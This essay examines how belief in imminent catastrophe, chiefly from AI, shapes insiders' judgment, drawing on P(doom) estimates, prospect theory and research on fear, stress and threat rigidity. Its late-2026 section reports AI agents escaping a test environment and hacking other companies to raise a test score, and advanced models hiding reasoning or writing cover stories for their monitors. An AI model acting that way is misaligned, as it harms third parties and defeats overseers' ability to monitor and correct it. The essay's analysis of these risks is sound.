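# How belief in imminent catastrophe affects the judgment of people trying to prevent it

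## What the question is and how distorted judgment can be recognised

Some people who work to prevent a catastrophe believe that it is close and that their own work may help decide whether it happens. Nuclear strategists and climate scientists have at times believed this, as have apocalyptic movements, groups organised around the expectation that the present world will soon end. In the 2020s many researchers who build and test artificial intelligence came to believe it too. People in this position choose jobs, spend money, publish or withhold research and decide whether to protest while afraid and short of time. Whether the belief makes those decisions worse can be studied without settling whether the catastrophe is coming.

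### What AI insiders were saying in late 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two other companies, including the AI development platform Hugging Face. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

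The public argument about extinction followed in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act according to human goals, replied publicly that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger rates the risk from existing models as low, a qualification that most retellings dropped. He worries about later systems that improve themselves until they reach superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's, and he said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning them.

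People in the field call such a figure a P(doom), meaning a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training AI models on human feedback, published his own the same day, when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three. He said the numbers expressed his subjective beliefs and that he had no model that could produce precise ones.

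By November he sounded more worried. He told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems would run the world and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. He also said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). He gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that misaligned AI would leave a listener dead, enslaved or caught in the collateral damage within a year (Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*). Then, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he described the risk of takeover over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" and estimated a one-in-three chance of superintelligence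 within a year if development does not slow (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

Other well-known figures fall in a similar range. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. Amodei's number is for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes much lower estimates from a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which AI systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Hinton told the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

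Late that November, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. They said that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release the strongest internal models. The models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a cover story for the people monitoring it. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely, and there was also debate about keeping the best models for internal use only. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic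 said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company may hold back even at a cost.

So people with similar fears and much the same evidence have acted quite differently. Coxon left, Hubinger stayed, and Christiano joined the board of a company that he does not think is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A single percentage leaves out parts of their beliefs that explain at least some of the difference.

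### The parts of perceived urgency

Perceived urgency is how near, likely, grave and preventable a person believes a catastrophe to be. Each of these can change independently of the others. Christiano's September statement covers all four. For likelihood, he gives the 4% and 15%, and he thinks AI that can do AI research unaided is several months to several years away. The harm he describes is permanent loss of control, after which "most people could die", and he believes AI developers have a lot of power to improve matters on their own.

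Probability gets the most attention, but it guides action only together with controllability. Suppose someone is considering a costly step. Let *p₀* be the probability of catastrophe if she does not take it, *p₁* the probability if she does, and *L* the size of the loss. The step then prevents an expected loss of

(*p₀* − *p₁*) × *L*

and she has to weigh that against its cost. The headline probability *p₀* enters only through the difference. A person who puts doom at 90% and can do nothing about it has no reason, on this reckoning, to sacrifice anything for prevention. A person who puts it at 5%, and could bring it down to 4%, has a very strong one. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote in a post collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% higher chance of getting through alive. That is a claim about *p₀* −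 *p₁*, and it would make sense at almost any P(doom). Controllability also matters for how people feel. A person can dread an event that nobody could stop, but guilt about it requires the thought that one might have helped.

Gravity affects the same calculation through *L*. If *L* is the death of everyone, the product is enormous even when the difference in probability is too small for anyone to measure. A guess that some act lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point can then seem to outweigh every ordinary consideration. Gravity also rules out learning by trial and error, since there is no second attempt. People who sound equally alarmed may have different outcomes in mind. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, whom Zeteo also quotes, said he did not know his probabilities for literal extinction but saw a number of ways AI could go poorly for humanity.

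Nearness determines which steps are available at all, and it is the main source of time pressure. Christiano thinks that the AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. As Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports, he expects the security work to take months at least and possibly six to 12. If superintelligence is ten years away that is a modest delay, but if it is one year away the repair could use up all the time there is. The period attached to a forecast therefore matters as much as the percentage. Spread evenly, Hubinger's 10% over a decade comes to about 1% a year, and Christiano's 15% over three years to a little over 5%. (Hubinger presumably would not spread it evenly, given what he says about present models.)

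People who disagree about how near a catastrophe is do not always disagree about policy. Patel (2026) hosted a debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 would yield AI more competent than any human expert at above 50%. Ege Erdil put it at about 20%. By Patel's account, they agreed that the gap was not huge and that society needs a workable plan in either case. The gap seems more likely to matter for private decisions, such as whether to begin a five-year degree.

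### What counts as a distortion

A distortion is a choice or estimate that the same person, with the same evidence and values, would reject when calm. This definition does not depend on whether the person turned out to be right or whether outsiders find the behaviour strange.

Critics of alarmed people, and sometimes their defenders, fail to distinguish three things: a false belief, a true belief badly acted on, and an unusual action that the belief justifies. A researcher who calmly follows a bad argument to a P(doom) of 60% is mistaken, but fear did not cause the mistake, and only a better argument will correct it. Her estimate is a distortion only if she would drop it when calmer without learning anything new. In the second case, the danger is as great as she thinks, but it leads her to rush out a safety tool that she has not tested. In the third, she gives up a fortune or leaves an excellent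 job, which looks unbalanced to someone who thinks the danger is imaginary but may be quite sensible if it is real.

Wilkins runs into this last difficulty in asking why researchers like Christiano, if they truly believe what they say, don't spend every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls". This assumes that people who hold the belief should turn to sabotage, when they should do whatever lowers the probability of catastrophe with acceptable downsides. Christiano says he joined the board because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk. He might be wrong about that, but ordinary conduct does not show that a person is insincere, any more than drastic conduct shows that a person has lost their judgment.

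An example from outside AI shows how the definition works. A firefighter arrives at a house full of smoke, hears a voice inside and breaks down the door. She acts fast, under threat, and destroys someone's property. But she would make the same choice the next day given the same facts, so her judgment was not distorted. This is true even if the smoke came from a burnt pan and the voice from a radio, because the evidence she had at the time supported breaking in. If the door was unlocked and she was too keyed up to try the handle, however, she would reject that choice when calm. That is a small distortion in an otherwise sound decision. Skipping a check in a real emergency is probably a common form of distortion.

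Suppose a parent fears that a baby will stop breathing in the night, and hardly sleeps for a year in order to keep watch. The feared event is possible and would be terrible, and on the first night of a high fever any calm parent would stay up. By the tenth month, though, the parent is exhausted, drives badly, is short with the child and would be slow to notice a real emergency. A calm parent who cared just as much and knew just as much would have arranged shifts, asked a doctor how large the risk was, or bought a monitor. The distortion lies in the policy of staying up every night, even though each night's decision looked defensible at the time. But if the child has a condition that requires constant watching and nobody else can do it, a calm parent might stay up too, in which case doing so would not be a sign of distorted judgment.

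The example of the parent also shows a weakness in the test, because the person best placed to apply it is too frightened to do so. Nobody can observe how a frightened person would judge if calm, so researchers use substitutes: what people committed themselves to beforehand, what they say afterwards, what calmer colleagues with similar views would choose, or what happens in an experiment that frightens a random half of the participants. These substitutes are all imperfect. For instance, people looking back know how things turned out, and colleagues are calmer partly because they hold different beliefs.

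Christiano's own figures are a good test case. He gave 4% for the coming year in September and something like 10% in November. The rise need not be a sign of panic, because his evidence had changed. Constantin reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. The rise may also be smaller than it looks. His November figure was "more like 10% than 1%", which is a statement about orders of magnitude, and 4% is also closer in ratio to 10% than to 1%. The 20% from Toronto covers a wider event, since it includes collateral damage. To call the change a distortion, a critic would need more than these numbers. They would have to show that Christiano would have given a different figure on the same evidence if he had been calm.

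### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Suppose a study found that AI safety researchers sleep worse and take bigger gambles with their careers than other computer scientists. The belief in catastrophe might have caused both, or people who were already anxious or drawn to high stakes might have chosen a field that suited them. Comparing the two groups would not be enough to distinguish these explanations. It would help to follow the same people from before they came to hold the belief, or to compare people who heard the same alarming news at different times.

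Selection also affects whose fears the public hears. Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures on the July statement with company headcounts from LinkedIn. By his count, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi, 2026), 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's signed, or about 4% overall. A much larger share of the best-known people signed. Not signing is weak evidence of disagreement, particularly as *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Still, the signatories and the two dozen people who spoke to Mills chose to come forward. Those two dozen can establish that a fear exists inside a company, but not how many of their colleagues share it.

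Money and status also distort judgment, and not always in the same direction. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and Axios notes that many people took it for either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing. An employee with shares could have a motive to exaggerate the product's power or to play down its dangers. Thomas's remark about burning his equity was a reply to the marketing theory and is some evidence against it, though actually burning the equity would be stronger evidence. Harford points out that people also make forecasts to win attention or build a reputation, and recalls the early economic forecaster Roger Babson, who did well by heavily advertising his more successful predictions. If a researcher under all these influences makes a poor choice, alarm is only one possible cause.

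The estimates are also not independent of one another. The mathematician Olle Häggström had already come to expect transformative AI sooner before Christiano's interview came out, and Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, says the interview strengthened that expectation. Deferring to a well-qualified colleague is reasonable, but an outsider who treats the two experts' alarm as independent counts some of the same evidence twice.

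People also can't check these forecasts in the usual way. Tetlock's method is to define an event precisely, set a deadline and wait, which Harford calls "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is the death of everyone. Survival until 2036 would not refute Hubinger's forecast either, because an event with a 10% chance usually does not happen. Tetlock's current project partly addresses this by also forecasting smaller disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives, because people can score those forecasts. For the other forecasts, researchers can learn little from the outcome about whether a person judged well, so they have to examine how the person reached the decision.

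Few studies look directly at people who work on AI risk, so most of the evidence comes from laboratory work on stress and risk, research on climate scientists and activists, the record of apocalyptic movements, and nuclear history. Each of these applies imperfectly to people who work on AI risk. A volunteer's hour of stress over a small sum of money is different from years of fearing that one's family will die, and a sect whose prophecy had no evidence is a doubtful model for researchers who can point to a break-in at Hugging Face.

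### Under-reaction

Calm people can be wrong about a danger, even though the definition of distortion uses the calm person as its standard. They may be calm because they have not taken in the evidence. Under-reaction means doing less about a real danger than one's own evidence and values call for, and it can do far more harm than a false alarm.

OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios, and said that it forced the company to pause its own model training. The pause may simply have been a response to new evidence. But the word "viscerally" suggests that he had known of such dangers without feeling them, and that the feeling contributed to the decision. If so, his earlier calm was a worse guide to the danger than his alarm. Anthropic also came to take a more serious view of its own incidents.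 In July, after Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, the company described this as more a failure of operations than of alignment. By September it had found a fourth case, and Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that it was stressing the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness.

The security experts whom Hall interviewed are less alarmed by the same events. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits says they have generally been security incidents, and that better security practice may be an easier place to start. He declines to predict the future, and admits that alignment looks much harder to work on. His advice could be sound whether or not Hubinger is right about the next decade. But people would be under-reacting if they assumed that what works for this year's incidents will also work for much more capable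 systems. In Washington there is even more pressure to stay calm. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* describes Trump administration officials resisting any move to rein in AI development, and a president who deflects questions about safety and stresses the race with China instead.

Over-reacting to one danger can cause under-reaction to another. Harford, for example, thinks P(doom) draws attention away from nuclear war, pandemics and financial collapse. No threshold for responding to warnings avoids both errors. Someone who responds to every well-founded warning of a 10% chance of disaster will respond needlessly nine times in ten. Each response is still the right choice if it works and the loss it prevents is more than ten times the loss from responding.

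## Risk tolerance under fear, stress and time pressure

Most responses to a warning are themselves risky. A company that pauses its training runs may give up its lead for nothing, and a researcher who publishes a frightening result may set off a panic. How people respond therefore depends partly on their risk tolerance, which is how much chance of a bad result they accept for a chance of a good one. Psychologists have found evidence that an emergency can lower risk tolerance, perhaps because frightened people cling to whatever seems safe, and that it can raise it, perhaps because people feel they have nothing left to lose.

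### Choosing between losses

The best-known evidence that people gamble when things look bad is an experiment about an imaginary disease. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to suppose that an outbreak would kill 600 people if nothing were done. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and another with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody, and 72% took the certain option. Another 155 students chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% took the gamble.

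Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky had published two years earlier, explains the switch. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, usually what they have or expect, and each further unit of gain or loss affects them less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the felt size of an outcome is the square root of the number of lives. In terms of lives saved, the certain option is worth √200, or about 14, and the gamble is worth ⅓ × √600, or about 8, so people prefer the certain option. In terms of deaths, the certain option feels like −√400, or −20, and the gamble feels like −⅔ × √600, or about −16, so they prefer the gamble. They would keep preferring it until the chance of 600 deaths passed about 82%, when it would cause about 490 deaths on average, compared with 400 under the certain option.

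The prospect of a catastrophe can easily put people in this position. Someone whose reference point is an ordinary future, in which her children grow old, may see every realistic option as a loss. To her, a cautious policy means accepting part of that loss for certain, while a reckless one offers some chance of avoiding it entirely.

Under prospect theory, people who fear a catastrophe may gamble or play it safe, depending on how likely they think it is. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people give small probabilities more weight than they deserve, which helps explain why people pay so much for insurance. On this account, someone who puts the chance of doom at 2% might give up too much for safety, while someone who puts it at 90% might take long shots.

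The wording of the disease problem still affects people's choices in hypothetical scenarios. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, gave 780 Americans a version in which a pandemic threatened 600,000 people. On a six-point scale, preference for the gamble averaged 2.80 when the wording was about lives saved and 3.61 when it was about deaths. Their regression test for framing found no effect, but it seems to have estimated the effect for a person who scores zero on every emotion scale, and the scales start at one. The evidence from a real emergency is weaker. In a reply to reviewers, Lu and colleagues cite Hameleers (2021), who found during COVID-19 that gain and loss wording did not consistently change support for specific policies. People who have followed a danger for months probably have their own way of describing it,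 so a researcher's wording influences them less.

### Fear and anger

The disease problem changes how a choice is presented without inducing fear. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner studied fear and anger directly in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001). They first measured how fearful and how angry 75 students generally were, then gave them the disease problem. Fearful students tended to avoid the gamble and angry students tended to take it, whichever wording they read. Next, 601 students estimated how likely they were, compared with their peers, to experience events such as having a heart attack or marrying someone wealthy. Fearful students were pessimistic, while angry students were optimistic, much like happy students. A study of 118 people found that the gap between angry and fearful people was much smaller for events whose certainty and controllability were clear. Lerner and Keltner saw the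 same opposing patterns when they induced fear and anger experimentally.

Their explanation is that each emotion comes with a view of the world that affects other judgments. A frightened person feels uncertain and not in control, so she expects things to go badly and avoids chance. An angry person feels sure of what is happening and able to change it. If this is right, it matters a good deal whether people who expect a catastrophe are mostly afraid of it or mostly angry at whoever is causing it.

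Lu and colleagues ran their survey as a replication of the first three of these studies, and only part of the fear result held up. More fearful people were clearly more pessimistic (the correlation between fear and optimism was −0.39), but they were about as willing to gamble as anyone else (−0.03). Angrier people were slightly more willing to gamble (0.10). The original result on fear and gambling came from the study of only 75 students, so it is not very surprising that the replication differed.

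The replication also shows why it would be hard to predict what a particular alarmed person will do. People prone to fear also tended to be prone to anger, with a correlation of 0.54. Anger predicted optimism only after Lu and colleagues adjusted for fear and happiness. Without the adjustment, angrier people were a little more pessimistic than average.

Fear seems to make people more cautious. Wake, Wormwood and Satpute (2020), in *The influence of fear on risk taking*, combined 136 results from 9,544 participants and found an average correlation of 0.22 between fear and caution. Caution meant either taking fewer risks or judging risks to be greater. The effect was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation between people, and it was stronger when participants played for real money (0.31) than when they did not (0.14). Individual results ranged from −0.52 to 0.84. Fear went with significantly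 more caution in 76 of the 136 results and with significantly more risk taking in four.

The research is thinnest on choices framed as losses, which resemble those in an emergency. Only five of the results that Wake and colleagues collected came from gambles that experimenters had presented as losses. Their average effect was −0.05, essentially zero, against 0.23 for the 32 results from gambles presented as gains. With so few studies, the difference could easily be chance. But fear could plausibly make people protective of what they could win and do little to restrain them once they expect to lose anyway.

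Some people may react to anxiety by taking more risk. In a University of Alberta thesis, Leota used a task in which each pump of a balloon adds to the player's winnings, but the player loses them if the balloon bursts. He found that people whose temperament inclines them to pursue rewards took more risks. He suggested that they escape anxiety by pursuing a goal intensely, which makes them less sensitive to bad outcomes. People who start ambitious technology companies plausibly have that temperament, although this is a guess.

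Research after the September 11 attacks broadly matched Lerner and Keltner's findings. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, by Lerner and other colleagues, reported on a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans. Fear raised people's estimates of risk and their plans for precautions, while anger lowered both. However, precautions do not always reduce risk. A person who drives across the country because she is afraid to fly has taken a precaution against terrorism but made her journey more dangerous.

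### Stress and hurry

In experiments, stress tends to increase risk-taking, while fear tends to reduce it. *Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand, 2016) combined 32 datasets with 1,829 participants, comparing people whom experimenters had put under stress with people they had not. The stressed people took more risks, pursued rewards more and made worse decisions, by an average of 0.17 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen stressed participant would take more risks than a randomly chosen unstressed one about 55% of the time. The effect was larger, at 0.26, in tasks where pursuing rewards was a losing strategy, and almost absent, at 0.01, in the others.

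The pattern looks more like a loss of control or skill than a greater taste for risk, which should have shown up in both kinds of task. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), another meta-analysis, found that stress impaired working memory and cognitive flexibility, which people need to track several outcomes and drop a strategy that has stopped working. Mistakes can also look like a taste for risk. Suppose a calm person takes the safe option nine times in ten. If stress makes her choose at random a fifth of the time, she will take the safe option only 82% of the time, and an experimenter will record a greater appetite for risk although her preferences have not changed.

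Stress may also affect risks that involve trusting other people differently from risks that don't. In *The Effects of Social Context and Acute Stress on Decision Making*, participants could stake money on a gamble or entrust it to a partner. They put up similar amounts in each case without stress, but under stress they gambled more and entrusted less to their partners. That combination would be unhelpful in people who need to reach an agreement with their rivals to slow down.

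Time pressure is different from stress, though the two often occur together. In *Tempus Fugit* (2013), Martin Kocher, Julius Pahlke and Stefan Trautmann gave people only a few seconds to choose between gambles. Participants were as cautious about gains as they were without time pressure, but they also became cautious about losses, where people with plenty of time had gambled. A short deadline can therefore cancel the risk-seeking over losses that prospect theory describes, and it doesn't always make people reckless.

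Hurry seems more likely to cause trouble by making people fail to notice things or stop for them. In *"From Jerusalem to Jericho"* (1973), John Darley and Daniel Batson asked 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk, either on the parable of the Good Samaritan or on jobs for seminary graduates. The researchers told some students that they were late, some that they were just on time and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Among the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those on time and 10% of those who were late.

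The late group contained only ten students, one of whom helped, so the exact percentages mean little. Of the students who were about to speak on the Samaritan, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others, but in a sample this small the difference could be chance. Some of the hurried students arrived looking anxious and may have felt torn between the man in the doorway and the person waiting for their talk. Others may never have registered that he needed help. Darley and Batson therefore did not conclude that the hurried students were callous. Many would probably have rejected the choice not to stop when calm, which would make it a distortion. People who believe everyone's survival depends on meeting a deadline might similarly ignore or fail to notice a colleague's objection, or a safety check that is not on their own list.

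### Threat rigidity

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argue in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* that individuals, groups and organisations tend to become rigid when they perceive a danger to their vital interests. They take in less information, because their attention narrows and they use fewer channels. Control also tightens, so that fewer people make the decisions and those people sit higher in the hierarchy. As a result, they tend to fall back on the response they know best.

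Rigidity, or falling back on familiar routines under threat, can be useful. A fire crew that reverts to its drill will usually do well at an ordinary house fire, and debating alternatives would slow it down. But *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009), a paper on emergency response, warns that rigidity can be maladaptive when a crisis is new or very large, and a catastrophe caused by AI would be both. Rigidity also differs from caution. If a company is best at building and releasing models quickly, falling back on that under threat may be the riskiest thing it can do.

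Staw and colleagues based their theory on earlier research on stress and groups and collected no new data. More than four decades later, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, found that researchers had used the theory widely but had developed it little and often departed from its assumptions. They ask for clearer answers about which threats make organisations rigid and under what conditions. Threat rigidity is therefore a plausible tendency with many illustrations, but researchers cannot yet use it to predict confidently how a particular company will respond to a threat.

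Clark Gilbert's 2005 work distinguished between an organisation's failure to change where it puts its resources and its failure to change how it uses them. According to ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, Gilbert argued that managers have to see a change as a threat before they will move resources, but that the same perception makes their routines more rigid. For instance, an AI company alarmed by a containment failure might hire 50 more testers but have them run the same tests that missed the problem.

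Threat rigidity predicts that people retreat to the familiar, while prospect theory predicts that they gamble, so the two seem to contradict each other. In *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* (2001), Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber tried to separate the aspects of a threat that each theory covers. Roughly, threat rigidity is about losing control of a situation, and prospect theory is about expecting losses. In their study, threats had the effects that earlier work predicted, but opportunities did not. George et al. (2006) also combine the two theories to explain how managers respond to pressures on their organisation's legitimacy. If the distinction holds for AI companies, one that expects to lose to a rival might take bigger risks, while one that feels it is losing control of events might retreat into routine. However, a company in a race could easily feel both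 threats at once.

What outsiders know about AI companies in late 2026 only partly fits the theory. Employees told Axios that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, which we would expect if information had stopped reaching the top, but employees of companies under no threat say this too. The theory also predicts that threatened organizations fall back on their most practiced responses. OpenAI instead paused its own model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and pausing is unlikely to be the most practiced response of a company that exists to train models.

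### The desperate gamble

In the disease problem, people may accept a worse average result because a certain loss feels so bad. But someone who thinks the situation is bad enough can also take an extreme gamble without any special taste for risk or error in reasoning. Suppose a desperate plan would leave humanity a 10% chance of survival. Someone who believes the chance is 5% without the plan will conclude that the plan doubles it, but if the chance is actually 50%, the plan cuts it by four fifths.

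When the only possible outcomes are that everyone survives or everyone dies, risk tolerance makes no difference. A timid person and a bold one should both choose the plan with the higher probability of survival, so if they disagree about the plan, they must disagree about the probabilities. Someone who thinks survival is unlikely can therefore be justified in taking a gamble that looks insane to a more optimistic colleague, even if both are calm and reason perfectly well.

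The costs of error are lopsided, however. If the pessimist is right, the plan gains five percentage points of survival, and if the optimist is right it loses 40. Let *q* be the probability that the pessimistic figure is correct, and suppose that 50% is the only alternative. The chance of survival without the plan is then

0.05*q* + 0.50(1 − *q*)

and this is less than 10% only if *q* is more than 8/9, or about 89%. A person who is 80% sure of the pessimistic figure should put survival without the plan at 14% and refuse. Being fairly confident that things are hopeless is not enough, because most of the remaining hope lies in the possibility that one is wrong.

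Even a person confident enough to justify the plan may do better by waiting. If she is 95% confident of the pessimistic figure, the chance of survival is 7.25% without the plan and 10% with it. But if she could first find out which figure was right, and the plan would still be available, she could use it only if the pessimistic figure was right. The chance of survival would then be 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 50%, or 12%. Short timelines, the belief that AI able to cause or prevent catastrophe will arrive within a few years, make desperate plans more attractive partly because they seem to rule out waiting. An error about how much time is left can therefore do as much harm as an error about the odds.

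The example also assumes that the 10% estimate for the plan is right. A desperate plan usually has no track record, and the person proposing it has usually thought more about how it could work than about how it could fail. The two estimates may also be linked. If AI systems are easier to control than she fears, humanity's chances would be better without the plan and perhaps with it too, so the loss from acting could be smaller than 40 points.

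Most of the risk estimates AI researchers give publicly would not justify drastic measures. Paul Christiano's 15% risk over three years leaves an 85% chance of avoiding an irreversible loss of control in that time, and Dario Amodei's 25% leaves a 75% chance that things do not go really badly. A drastic plan would have to offer better odds than these to be worth trying. People who put the risk at 95% are in a different position, and their arguments about drastic measures with people who put it at 15% are unlikely to make progress until they discuss the estimates.

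Fear can affect a decision by changing people's estimates of the odds. Lu and colleagues found that fearful people respond much like anyone else to the disease problem, in which the experimenter supplies the odds. But fearful people in the same survey were more pessimistic, and in a real emergency people have to estimate the odds themselves. Someone with an ordinary tolerance for risk could therefore choose a desperate gamble because fear had lowered her estimate of the chance of survival from 50% to 5%. This is a conjecture, since the survey asked about personal misfortunes such as car theft and divorce. If it did happen, a colleague who checked only her reasoning from that estimate would miss the distortion, because each step would be correct.

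### From minutes of stress to years of dread

Laboratory stress usually lasts minutes. Participants give a speech to an unfriendly panel and do arithmetic aloud, or hold a hand in ice water, and soon afterwards make choices about small sums of money. The source of the stress may matter even within this narrow range. Starcke and Brand found an effect of 0.19 standard deviations for psychological stressors such as the speech, and one of 0.09, which they could not distinguish from zero, for physical stressors such as the ice water.

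Most of the fear research also concerns incidental fear, meaning fear unrelated to the decision. Wake and colleagues focused on it because it gives a clearer view of the underlying psychology. A person who has just watched a horror film has no reason to treat a lottery differently, so any change in her choices is easy to interpret. But an AI researcher who fears a takeover is afraid of the thing she is deciding about, so some of the fear's effect on her decisions may be reasonable.

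Real events may also have more influence than staged ones. In *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*, Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2024) showed people a nature documentary, a tense scene from *The Shining* or old news footage of the "mad cow" crisis, in which people died of a brain disease apparently caught from infected beef. Participants then said how much guaranteed money they would accept instead of a lottery that paid either £12 or nothing. The news footage changed their valuations more than the horror film did, and the changes were greater when participants had not been told the odds. Only men showed the effect. Participants' reported fear did not predict their choices after either clip, so it is unclear whether fear was responsible.

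There is little evidence that researchers can predict the effects of intense fear by scaling up the small effects of mild fear. Wake and colleagues found no reliable link between how much a study's groups differed in fear and how much they differed in risk taking (a correlation of 0.11 across 53 results). Fear ten times as strong might produce much more caution, the same amount, or a switch to recklessness at a level no ethical experiment would reach.

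Long-term anxiety is perhaps a closer stand-in for dread. Anxiety and caution had an average correlation of 0.33 in studies that compared people with and without anxiety disorders, and 0.16 in studies of anxious temperament in the general population. This suggests that fear lasting for years need not make people take more risks. But people with an anxiety disorder tend to be anxious about many things, and may be quite different from a healthy person with one frightening belief. The results for clinical groups also varied widely. The chronic strain that some AI safety workers report includes exhaustion and guilt as well as fear.

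Laboratory experiments that measure a single choice also don't show how risks build up. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) points out that risky decisions outside the laboratory often come in a series in which each one changes the danger of the next, as when one cigarette does little harm but leads to a habit. Someone who expects a catastrophe within three years may make hundreds of small decisions to skip a review or work through another weekend, without any of them feeling like a gamble.

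Studies that follow the same organisation through a long threat are rarer. Amabile and Conti (1999) studied a large high-technology company before, during and after a major downsizing, using threat-rigidity theory to predict the effects. Creativity and most of the conditions that support it declined during the downsizing and recovered only modestly afterwards. Losing a job is a much smaller danger than human extinction, but these employees lived with the threat for months, in the place where they had to make their decisions.

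## Time horizons: saving, sprinting and giving up the long term

Someone who expects a catastrophe also has to decide how far ahead to consider the consequences of her choices. This time horizon affects whether she pays into a pension, starts a degree, has children or gets enough sleep. Fear might shorten it for no good reason, but real danger should shorten it too, and some arithmetic helps to tell the two apart.

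### What a hazard rate implies

The hazard rate, *h*, is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. If *h* stays the same every year, the chance of reaching year *t* is

(1 − *h*)ᵗ

A 10% risk of catastrophe per decade is about 1% a year, and it leaves a 73% chance of getting through 30 years without one. If the risk is 10% per year, that chance falls to about 4%. Someone who believes the risk is 10% per decade should plan for old age much as her neighbours do, but she would have little reason to if she believed it was 10% per year.

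Few people who work on AI risk think the hazard rate is constant, though, and how the risk changes over time can matter more than any single estimate of it. Paul Christiano's estimate of 15% over three years implies about a 20% chance of reaching year 30 if the danger continues at that rate, but an 85% chance if it disappears after those three years.

Uncertainty about the hazard rate also lengthens the horizon. Suppose a person thinks the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 10% a year. If she plans using the average, 5.5%, she will put her chance of surviving 30 years at 18%. The correct figure is 39%, the average of her chances of survival at the two rates. If she does survive that long, the rate was probably 1%.

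### Dropping the pension

Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, has not paid into his retirement account for about ten years. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long studied how to make advanced AI behave as intended. He thinks humanity more likely than not has less than a decade left, according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. A year earlier, he had told the Atlantic that he was not saving (Wong, 2025, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*). In the same article, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said he expected everything to be automated by the time he could draw on retirement savings, if people were still around.

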